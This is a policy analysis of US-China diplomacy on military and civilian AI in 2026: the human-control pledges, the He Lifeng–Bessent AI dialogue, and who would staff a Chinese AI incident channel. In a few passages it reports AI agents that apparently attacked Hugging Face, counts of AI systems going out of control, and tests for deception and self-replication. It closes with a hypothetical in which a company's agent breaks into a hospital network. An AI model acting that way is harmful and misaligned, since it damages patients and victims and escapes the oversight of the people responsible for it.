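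Xi's sentence was not new either. At the White House in September, he had said the two sides should "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). If he made a new promise in Shenzhen about military operations, his government's published wording hardly changed.

Beijing has confirmed Bessent's announcements before. After the May summit, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this within days, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The Chinese government's website then published Guo's words in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). No similar Chinese confirmation of the military understanding is known.

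On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written four-point declaration. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published nearly identical versions, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). Press accounts of the declaration do not mention AI, although it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence. Adding that sentence would have required Russia's agreement, which may be why nobody did.

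Bessent was at the meeting with Xi, so he could hear what Xi said, but he had less authority to explain what it meant for the military. According to UDN, Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, his trade representative, two White House aides and the ambassador to China. Xi brought Cai Qi, He Lifeng, Wang Yi, the finance minister, the head of the NDRC and three others, none of them from the armed forces. The Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, was visiting Italy and Britain that week, according to China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

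Most likely, Xi repeated his general line about human control and the Americans understood it, or chose to present it, as a promise about military operations. He may instead have said something more specific that Beijing preferred not to publish. A statement from China's Foreign Ministry or Defence Ministry applying the principle to military operations would confirm Bessent's account.

The table compares the two promises as they stood in early December 2026.

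| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons, with a vaguer sentence on military AI | "Major" military operations |
| American source | White House readout | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary, which echoed the nuclear point | No reference to military use; Xi on human control of AI in general |
| Definitions | None | None |
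| Means of checking | None | None |
| Later joint text | None known | None known |

The next opportunity for a written statement was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet again, according to Ng. As of the start of that month, the meeting had not taken place, and neither government had said that military AI was on the agenda.

### China in international talks on military AI

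China's diplomats have also dealt with military AI in larger forums, where the Foreign Ministry speaks for the country. Its record there is mixed.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of international summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, China joined about 60 governments in supporting a general "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Xi accepted nearly the same principle in Lima two months later.

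China's refusal in Seoul therefore can't have been a rejection of human control over nuclear weapons. The timing fits three other explanations. Chinese diplomats may have lacked permission to accept a sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi was about to agree on with Biden, disliked the rest of the document, or objected to signing rules that American allies had drafted.

At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration. China again did not sign, and this time neither did the United States.

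The more formal United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, a Foreign Ministry diplomat, leads its delegation. The ministry's arms control department handles the subject in Beijing. It also held the nuclear talks of November 2023.

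Since 2018 China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It counts a weapon as one of these only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that found and attacked its own targets would fall outside the definition if an operator could switch it off. China's diplomats could sincerely say that such a drone was under human control, so a foreign government should ask what Xi means by the phrase before relying on it.

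China abstained when the General Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in late 2023. By October 2026, 163 states had backed a call in one of the Assembly's committees to negotiate an agreement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The treaty's members held a five-day review conference in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. On 21 November, they gave a group of government experts two years to write an agreement on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to American and Russian opposition.

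Neither report lists China among the main opponents. The conference works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the decision, and China evidently let it pass. The decision is a modest commitment to keep negotiating, but it is more than China accepted in Seoul or A Coruña. The American position is harder to reconcile with Bessent's announcement. The day after he praised the rule that humans should be involved in military decisions, American diplomats in Geneva finished resisting a binding version of it.

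### Whether only summits can produce commitments

Some officials and analysts think meetings between the two leaders are the only way to get serious commitments from China on military matters. Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, made a milder version of this argument in December 2026, when he defended the three-way Shenzhen summit and called a "leader-to-leader relationship" "tremendously important", according to The Korea Times.

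The record since 2023 gives this view considerable support. The Foreign Ministry's nuclear talks ended after one round. Its diplomats declined the Seoul blueprint, and the Geneva delegation on AI included nobody from the PLA. The statement on human control of nuclear weapons came only when Biden and Xi met. The 2014 rules for ships and aircraft also began with a conversation between presidents. One reason for this pattern is that no official below Xi can give orders to both diplomats and generals.

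The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are not treaties and create no legal duties. Neither defines its terms or provides a way to check compliance. The American and Chinese presidents also made a promise on commercial hacking in 2015, but China was no longer keeping it by 2018, according to the American government and private security firms.

China's firmest commitments on weapons came from ordinary treaty negotiations. In 1995 the members of the conventional weapons treaty adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese arms company was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes. China ratified the protocol in 1998, which legally bound the PLA to the ban. It also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and lets international inspectors visit declared sites. Diplomats from many governments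 negotiated that convention in Geneva over many years. The laser protocol took much less time, with expert meetings in 1994 and 1995 before its adoption at the conventional weapons treaty's first review conference in Vienna. Neither agreement depended on a summit between the American and Chinese presidents.

China's top leaders must have approved both treaties, at least in private. So Xi's consent is necessary, but he doesn't have to give it at a summit. He can also give it through written instructions to a delegation before a negotiation starts. Summits matter most when the two governments are barely talking at other levels, as in 2024, or when Beijing wants to do something for a particular American president.

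That last motive makes summit promises fragile, whereas a treaty stays in force when a president leaves. Biden left office two months after Lima, and nothing published from the 2026 summits repeats the sentence on nuclear weapons.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) proposes a sensible test for such meetings. The test is whether the May summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management, and whether later presidential meetings and diplomatic talks would confirm and extend the progress. The AI dialogue that the leaders agreed on in May passed the first part of that test, because officials have since met, but the promises on military AI have not passed it.

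### What the PLA would need in order to act

Xi's statements are useful inside the Chinese system because lower officials can cite them. Once he has agreed on something with another head of state, officials, including those in the armed forces, call it the leaders' consensus and present their own work as carrying it out. Defence Ministry spokesman Chen Xi said that the two sides at the November crisis communications meeting in Washington had discussed carrying out the consensus of the two heads of state, Xinhua reported. UDN reported that the ministry gave the same purpose for the maritime talks in Shanghai.

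A Chinese officer who met Americans to discuss nuclear software could be accused of giving away secrets, but he would be safer if Xi had publicly endorsed the subject. The Lima sentence offers that protection because it appears in China's own summary. Bessent's account of Shenzhen offers less, because an officer who relied on it would be citing the US Treasury secretary on what Xi had agreed.

The phrase is also too general to prove much about any one subject. Published accounts of the two November meetings cover crisis calls and encounters at sea, and mention no discussion of AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, as saying working teams should now make sure the presidents' understandings are put into practice. No such team is known to exist for military AI.

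For the PLA to change what it does, the CMC would have to turn the principle into orders. A rocket brigade cannot follow an instruction to "maintain human control", because the instruction does not tell its officers which tasks they may give to a machine. On nuclear weapons, the order would have to specify at least:

1. whether AI may raise an alarm about an incoming attack without a person checking the sensor data first;
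2. whether it may recommend a response, and whether commanders must also receive advice prepared without it;
3. who has to confirm a launch order, and how the system would stop if that person could not be reached.

The CMC may already have such rules, but the PLA doesn't publish its nuclear procedures, so outsiders would not know. A foreign government also could not tell whether the Lima statement had changed any of those procedures.

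Ordinary operations would be much harder to regulate. A ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and navies have used automatic guns for this for decades. Requiring human approval of every shot would leave the ship defenceless. The order would therefore have to distinguish defence from attack and specify how long an autonomous drone could operate after its last human instruction. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough.

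Even a clear rule requiring human involvement might fail in practice, because an officer who approves fifty recommendations an hour is technically involved in every decision but has little time to judge each one. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA has wanted AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. He said that without defined limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations.

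The PLA would also have little reason to accept limits that the American military had not. Frudd reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and that Congress had not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human responsibility for military decisions.

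The two sides could start with the nuclear promise, because it involves far fewer people and systems and both governments have published it. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won, the sentence that Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen. The declaration was not binding, but two years later they signed a treaty eliminating their countries' medium-range missiles, after their negotiators had agreed on lists of the missiles, deadlines for destroying them and inspections on each other's territory. China has so far refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing nuclear weapons, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An agreement on human control would not require China to give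 up any warheads, but the PLA would have to discuss how its commanders receive warnings and orders, which Chinese officers may guard even more closely than the number of missiles.

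## The AI dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on civilian AI. In September, Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first session with US Treasury Secretary Bessent as part of the two countries' trade talks. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, so he far outranks the director-general who led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024. Beijing took about four months to show publicly who would lead its side.

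### From the May summit to September

In May, only the American side had officials publicly associated with the dialogue. Bessent told CNBC during the Beijing summit that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices. He said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing, then added that he wanted some. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes both interviews and notes that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Beijing confirmed it.

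Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch an AI dialogue between the two governments, but he named no lead person, ministry or date. Bessent therefore had no announced counterpart on AI. A source cited by Quartz said Beijing spent weeks considering which ministries to send. In an essay after the summit, Sheehan tried to work out whom Washington should ask for.

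Beijing had reasons to want the talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee adds that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably regulate them while speeding up their use. The security agencies and the economic ministries would want different things from a dialogue, which may be one reason choosing a lead took so long.

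The May summit also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and Bessent was to chair the investment board. Neither board dealt with AI safety, but they gave the Treasury and its Chinese counterparts more reasons to meet.

Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu visited Washington on 22 and 23 July. He held consultations with the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, and met the White House's senior director for Asia, Ivan Kanapathy, as well as Colby of the Pentagon and members of Congress. Asked about the trip, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was ready to carry out what the presidents had agreed on AI, Global Times reported. The published list of Ma's meetings includes nobody from the Treasury.

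That same month Vice Premier He Lifeng spoke with Bessent by video and complained about new American trade curbs. Global Times described He at the time as China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States. So the diplomats spoke about AI in public, while the official who would lead the AI session was known for his work on trade.

On 7 September, thirteen days before the session, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about reports that the two countries might hold an AI dialogue within weeks. She said only that they were in communication on AI, according to Xinhua. Her answer doesn't prove that the ministry had been left out, since its spokespeople rarely confirm meetings early.

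### The New York session

He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation to New York for the eighth round of trade consultations. On Sunday 20 September he met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in its last sentence, after several lines on trade. It names no military officer and does not say which other Chinese officials took part in the AI discussion.

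Bessent described the meeting on trade and AI as "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

The best evidence of who led the dialogue comes from MOFCOM. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said on 24 September that He Lifeng and Bessent, "as the respective lead persons" of the two sides, had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese term in the state broadcaster CCTV's text of the briefing is *qiantouren*. His statement confirms a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN that the two men had chaired the session. The English account of the briefing in Global Times omits both the names and the term.

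MOFCOM's sentence may mean that the two men discussed AI as trade leads, a role Vice Premier He Lifeng already held, or that each now also leads for his country on AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, takes the second view and describes the two as having met to create the AI dialogue. No published Chinese document is known to set out He Lifeng's mandate on AI.

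Whether his mandate covers AI or only trade could matter later. If it covers only trade, AI is one item on a long agenda, and another leader could take it over when the talks become technical. If it also covers AI, the ministries already have someone to report to between rounds.

China and the United States count their AI meetings differently. China called the 2024 Geneva talks the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. MOFCOM also called the New York session the first, which is true only of the trade mechanism. *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak, reports that American officials described the talks planned for November as the first. References to a "first round" are therefore ambiguous without a date.

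### What the two sides agreed in September

Xi met Trump at the White House a few days after the New York session. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on 25 September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised the part on AI. The Chinese business magazine Caixin gave the terms in a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the scholar Gilad Abiri. The table compares the two versions.

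| Subject | White House | Chinese version, as given by Caixin |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which it says both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Subject matter | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
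| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

Apart from the names, the two versions match. That is an improvement on the two Geneva readouts.

The agreement mostly covers procedure. The two governments promised to meet again and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Neither version commits either government to test a model, delay a release or limit what a company may train. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

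The dispute over names is probably harmless for now. The White House claims that both sides agreed to say "super intelligence", but Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. A later agreement on "SI incidents" should define the term. Otherwise a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

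### Two ministries speaking for one dialogue

The MFA and MOFCOM have both spoken for China on the dialogue.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | MFA, Guo Jiakun | The two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| 24 July | MFA, Lin Jian | China is ready to carry out the leaders' understandings on AI |
| 7 September | MFA, Mao Ning | The two sides are in communication on AI |
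| 24 September | MOFCOM, He Yadong | The first AI dialogue took place under the trade mechanism, and follow-up work will stay there |
| 28 September | MFA, Guo Jiakun | China is willing to continue exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels" |
| 23 October | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | The two countries should jointly discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide |

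The MFA announced what the presidents had agreed and explained China's general position. MOFCOM reported the session and said where the work would continue. Guo did not mention trade on 28 September, four days after MOFCOM had placed the dialogue under its trade mechanism, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). His phrase "and other channels" also allowed for talks outside that mechanism.

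The MFA's aims are broader as well. Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Wang Yi made his remarks to two American visitors, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Common global rules go well beyond the September agreement, which covers an exchange of views on risks and benefits. A foreign government that listened only to the MFA might expect China to bring draft rules to the next session. Statements from MOFCOM and Bessent are the better guide to what the negotiators are discussing.

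Wang and He Lifeng are both Politburo members, so neither can simply overrule the other. If they disagreed about whether the dialogue should discuss global rules, either Xi would have to decide or one of them would have to give way.

### The November round

Both sides published some idea of what they wanted to discuss in November. The Chinese list comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media commentary account, which Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished. Someone connected with the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in the next round. The account saw three possible directions:

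1. The two sides could agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
2. They could settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report.
3. They could place AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

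Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. Yeni Safak reported that he had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

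The two agendas overlap on incidents and loss of control. The Chinese list does not include testing before release, although a shared definition of major risk would be a sensible first step towards it. The Chinese proposal on failures to report is surprisingly strict, since the September agreement only creates a reporting channel and the proposal would add consequences for not using it. But the proposal came from a commentary account, which can suggest ideas without binding any ministry, so it may never have been raised in the negotiations.

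UDN reported that the two governments had formally confirmed 27 November for the next round, and that their teams were preparing the agenda and the list of participants within the trade mechanism, partly online and partly in person. No other known report gives that date. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) supports part of the account, quoting Bessent as saying on 10 November that work on a new round had begun at Trump's direction, but he gave no date for it. On 24 November, a Caixin caption still gave only the month for the next dialogue. The date is slightly odd, because 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving, when many American officials are on holiday.

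As of early December 2026, there is no known report that the round took place, so any attendees and agreements are also unknown.

That silence is more telling because officials were publicising other meetings under the same trade mechanism. Chinese and American officials held their first farm talks under the Board of Trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and MOFCOM published an account the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Chinese side had also reported the AI session in New York within a day. It would be strange for both governments to announce a round, hold it and then say nothing about it. The round was most likely postponed, though officials may have held a smaller preparatory meeting without announcing it.

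Neither government has acknowledged a delay, but chips may have played a part. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. According to Mint, the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was due to discuss AI safety with the Chinese shortly afterwards. On 1 December MOFCOM attacked the limits on remote computing power and the Treasury's sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

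However, the farm talks went ahead a week after the chip rule, so the dispute had not stopped the trade mechanism as a whole. Beijing may have chosen to delay only the AI talks, to which the rule was most relevant. The same few officials may also have been too busy, with a summit in Shenzhen just finished and another coming up in Miami.

The White House's deadline of "by November" has passed. UDN described a looser deadline of the fourth quarter, which would give the two sides until the end of December. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported. Either the summit or the end of the truce could revive the dialogue or push it aside.

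### How the format differs from a ministry-led delegation

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | A director-general at the MFA | A vice premier and Politburo member |
| American lead | Officials from the White House and the State Department | The Treasury secretary |
| Setting | A separate one-day meeting on AI | One subject in a round of trade consultations |
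| Other Chinese bodies on AI | Five, which the MFA named | Not published |
| Chinese military | Absent | None reported |
| What followed | Two separate readouts and no second round | A summit agreement within a week |

The new format lets He Lifeng put an American proposal to the ministers concerned without going through the foreign minister. He also runs the office of Xi's economic commission, so a question from Bessent can reach Xi through very few people.

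Rank does not explain the whole result, though. Beijing wanted a successful state visit in September, and both presidents had already endorsed the dialogue in May, so a director-general might have agreed to the same modest terms.

The trade setting also has drawbacks. In New York, AI shared the agenda with tariffs, two new boards and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The public does not know whether either delegation included anyone who tests models. The American side's publicly named leaders were both economic officials.

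### Whether a trade vice premier can commit China on frontier models

He Lifeng's influence varies from one body to another. The table is an inference from rank and from each body's place in the system.

| Body | What a deal on frontier models would need from it | Whether He Lifeng could deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM | Export controls on models and AI technology | Yes; he already leads its talks with Washington |
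| NDRC | Drafting of rules on AI models | Probably; he used to run it, and his protégé does now |
| MIIT | Testing institutes and ethics review | Probably, though another vice premier may be responsible for it |
| MOST | Joint research on safety | Only with Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him and heads the commission it serves |
| CAC | Tests of public models during filing | Only with Cai Qi, who outranks him and heads the commission it serves |
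| PLA | Any limit on military models | No; only Xi could |

The top three rows give one reason to think that He Lifeng solves the problem. Nobody in the Geneva delegation could make MIIT or the NDRC act, but as vice premier he probably can. If Bessent proposed that Chinese and American institutes compare their tests of AI models' hacking ability, He Lifeng could ask MIIT to send its specialists, and MIIT would have little reason to refuse.

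A trade official may also gain direct power over developers. The export controls that MOFCOM and MOST proposed in October 2026 could cover some open releases, which the CAC's filing procedure does not clearly cover. If he could persuade the drafters to use the controls for safety, he could have a stronger legal tool for open models than the CAC.

The argument that He Lifeng only moves the problem starts with the CAC, the body best able to require safety tests. He can ask Cai Qi for its help, and would probably get it for something Xi had endorsed. But that help would come because of Xi's endorsement, and a lower-ranking lead with the same endorsement might also get it, only more slowly.

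The 2023 Measures do not cover models that companies keep in-house, so even an official of He Lifeng's rank would need either a new rule or an informal instruction to the companies. Both options would have drawbacks for Washington.

His record in his own field should make foreign governments cautious too. The US government says China has not kept a promise to ease supplies of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Sky News Arabia. China has extended its suspension of some export restrictions, so both sides accept that there was a deal but disagree about compliance.

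The sale of Nvidia's H200 chip is a closer parallel because it involves AI. The American government had approved sales to China, but Beijing slowed the purchases. Lee attributes this to a disagreement between Chinese officials who feared dependence on American chips and others who wanted more computing power. Bessent still spoke of a "paucity" of orders in November, The Straits Times reported, and he attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. A trade negotiator could not easily have promised those purchases while officials disagreed, even though buying chips is a trade matter.

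The trade mechanism also puts safety and chips in the same negotiation. A Chinese negotiator who wants the limits on chips eased would naturally ask for that in return for safety measures. Singer argues that Washington should reject such a trade in 2026, as it did in 2024, and should keep the talks to extreme risks, such as misuse that neither government can contain alone. That is good advice, but harder to follow when the same two people negotiate both subjects in the same week. A safety promise in a trade package might also lapse with the package, and the truce has only weeks left.

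Supporters of the format could answer that chip disputes would hamper separate AI talks anyway, so it is better to have someone present who can deal with them. In Geneva, the Chinese side soon turned to export controls although nobody from MOFCOM was there. The argument is fair, and it suggests that the trade setting did not create the link between chips and safety. The setting may still tighten that link, because a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths can now delay the AI talks too.

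On balance, He Lifeng can commit China to meetings, exchanges between testing institutes and export measures. He could probably commit it to extra tests on public chatbots if Cai Qi agreed beforehand. He cannot by himself commit it on models that companies keep in-house, and he has no authority over the PLA's models. He outranks the ministries, so their equal rank is no longer an obstacle, but he has no authority over the CAC.

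In the farm talks, a summit agreement led to a working group of officials who could discuss product regulation in detail. A similar group on AI could be a practical remedy. If He Lifeng and Bessent led it, with the CAC and MIIT as members, it would combine He's rank with the agencies' knowledge of models. It would also fit Sheehan's suggestion that the CAC handle testing within a broader delegation. Neither government is known to have proposed such a group.

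## Who would run an AI incident channel in China

The AI incident channel is the one thing the two presidents agreed to in September 2026 that needs staff. Someone in Beijing has to take a warning from Washington, perhaps at night, find out what happened and send an answer. He Lifeng will not do that himself. The work would fall to one of several Chinese bodies, none of which can do all of it.

### What is public about the channel

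The United States proposed the channel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* on 21 September that Bessent had put the proposal to Chinese officials in New York the day before, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week both governments had announced a channel.

The original American proposal covered incidents that count as threats to national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). EconoTimes reported that in November Bessent spoke more broadly of either government quickly notifying the other of a serious incident involving its models.

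Taken literally, Bessent's version has each country report on its own models, but the victim may notice an incident first. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack in July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. A useful channel would therefore also have to carry warnings from the victim's government.

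The threshold for a warning is still undecided. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side may set that threshold alone. The commentary also cites CLTR, a British research centre that counted 306 cases of AI systems going out of control in July 2026. If governments reported every such case, the duty officers would handle about ten a day. If each government reported only the cases it judged serious, it could withhold embarrassing ones.

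Nobody has said publicly who would staff either end of the channel, what a warning must contain or whether the receiving side has to reply. Bessent had planned to discuss the channel with He Lifeng in Shenzhen, but their talks had produced few tangible results by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the channel was working.

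### The Chinese bodies that could staff it

Five technical bodies have done enough work on AI safety to be candidates.

| Body | Answers to | Work on AI safety | Weakness as a contact point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | CAC | Led the drafting of the 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework; takes reports of cyber incidents | Needs the CAC's authority to give a company orders |
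| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | The state standards authority on paper; the CAC in practice | Published the 2024 framework; writes the test standards used in filing | A committee of experts with no emergency staff |
| CAICT | MIIT | Tests models and organises companies' voluntary pledges | No power to regulate |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own management, with support from the city government | Tests models for dangerous capabilities | Receives no incident reports from companies |
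| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | No single ministry, as far as outsiders know | Represents Chinese research institutions abroad | Cannot give orders to its members |

The framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of AI dangers. The 2024 version separates dangers in the technology itself, such as flawed models or poisoned training data, from dangers in how people use it. The 2025 version adds wider effects on society and proposes grading risks by the setting in which a system works, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. American and Chinese officials could use those three measures to define a serious incident. But both versions are advisory, so companies don't have to follow them.

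The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant test results. In 2025 its researchers tested leading Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They rated the results green, yellow or red, and no model was rated red. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the method is now more useful than the results.

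CnAISDA was set up as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had created. It brings together universities and institutes, including CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, and introduced itself abroad around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It is a good first contact for foreign scientists looking for Chinese colleagues, but not for a government reporting an attack, because it has no known emergency staff and cannot hold companies accountable.

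CNCERT is the best fit. It runs 12387, China's national hotline for cyber incidents, and belongs to FIRST, a worldwide association of incident-response teams whose members already warn each other of attacks. It has been under the CAC since 2018, when the government moved its parent organisation from MIIT, so a warning to CNCERT can quickly reach the regulator with the most power over AI services. But CNCERT has also published accusations that the United States hacked Chinese organisations, so American officials may hesitate to give it details of, for example, a vulnerable hospital.

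Two other bodies are candidates to run the channel. The Ministry of Public Security ran the Chinese end of the cybercrime hotline that followed the 2015 agreement, and its officers can investigate and make arrests. The trade negotiators, who conduct the dialogue, already know their American counterparts. In May, Fudan University described the trade teams as a relatively frequent and stable channel. Those contacts are a good reason for them to negotiate the incident channel's terms, but a trade official who received a technical warning would have to pass it on at once.

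CNCERT would most likely run a desk for technical messages, while He Lifeng's team or the Foreign Ministry would handle anything that might become a diplomatic dispute, judging by the work each body already does. If the channel's terms named the police or a security ministry instead, Washington should expect more secrecy and slower answers.

### The rules on reporting incidents

Chinese companies already have to report several kinds of trouble to their own authorities, with deadlines that are short by international standards.

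| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure | Their sector's regulator and the police | One hour |
| The same measures | Most other companies | The cyberspace office of their province | Four hours |
| Rules on security flaws in network products, 2021 | The maker of the product | MIIT's platform for sharing threat information | Two days |
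| Regulations on computer systems, 1994 | Organisations whose systems are involved in a crime | The local police | 24 hours |
| 2023 Measures on generative AI | Providers that find illegal content or misuse | The competent authorities | None fixed |

The one-hour and four-hour deadlines apply to the top three of four incident grades. For the top two, the provincial office has one more hour to tell the CAC in Beijing, while a critical infrastructure regulator has half an hour to tell the CAC and the police ministry.

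The authorities also share reports about flaws. MIIT's platform must pass them on to CNCERT and to a police information centre.

There is no deadline for telling a foreign government. The 2021 rules make that harder, because people who find security flaws may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese company could tell an American software firm about a security flaw in its hospital system, but could not lawfully tell the US government until the flaw became public.

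The Chinese authorities care whom companies report to first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet depends on, and told its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation in the United States. MIIT heard about it later, and in December it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information. The penalty was mild, but it taught companies to report to Beijing first.

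### A break-in at an American hospital

Suppose a Chinese company rents out an AI agent that writes and runs software for customers. One winter afternoon the agent breaks into an Ohio hospital's network, and doctors lose access to patients' records. Investigators trace the traffic to the company's servers in Hangzhou. Washington sends a warning at 3 p.m., which is 4 a.m. the next day in Beijing.

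1. **Someone receives the warning.** If it goes to CNCERT, an engineer can read the technical details and telephone the company. If it goes to the trade negotiators or the embassy, an official must first work out which agency to wake. The rules set no deadline for this step, and it could easily take longer than all the others.

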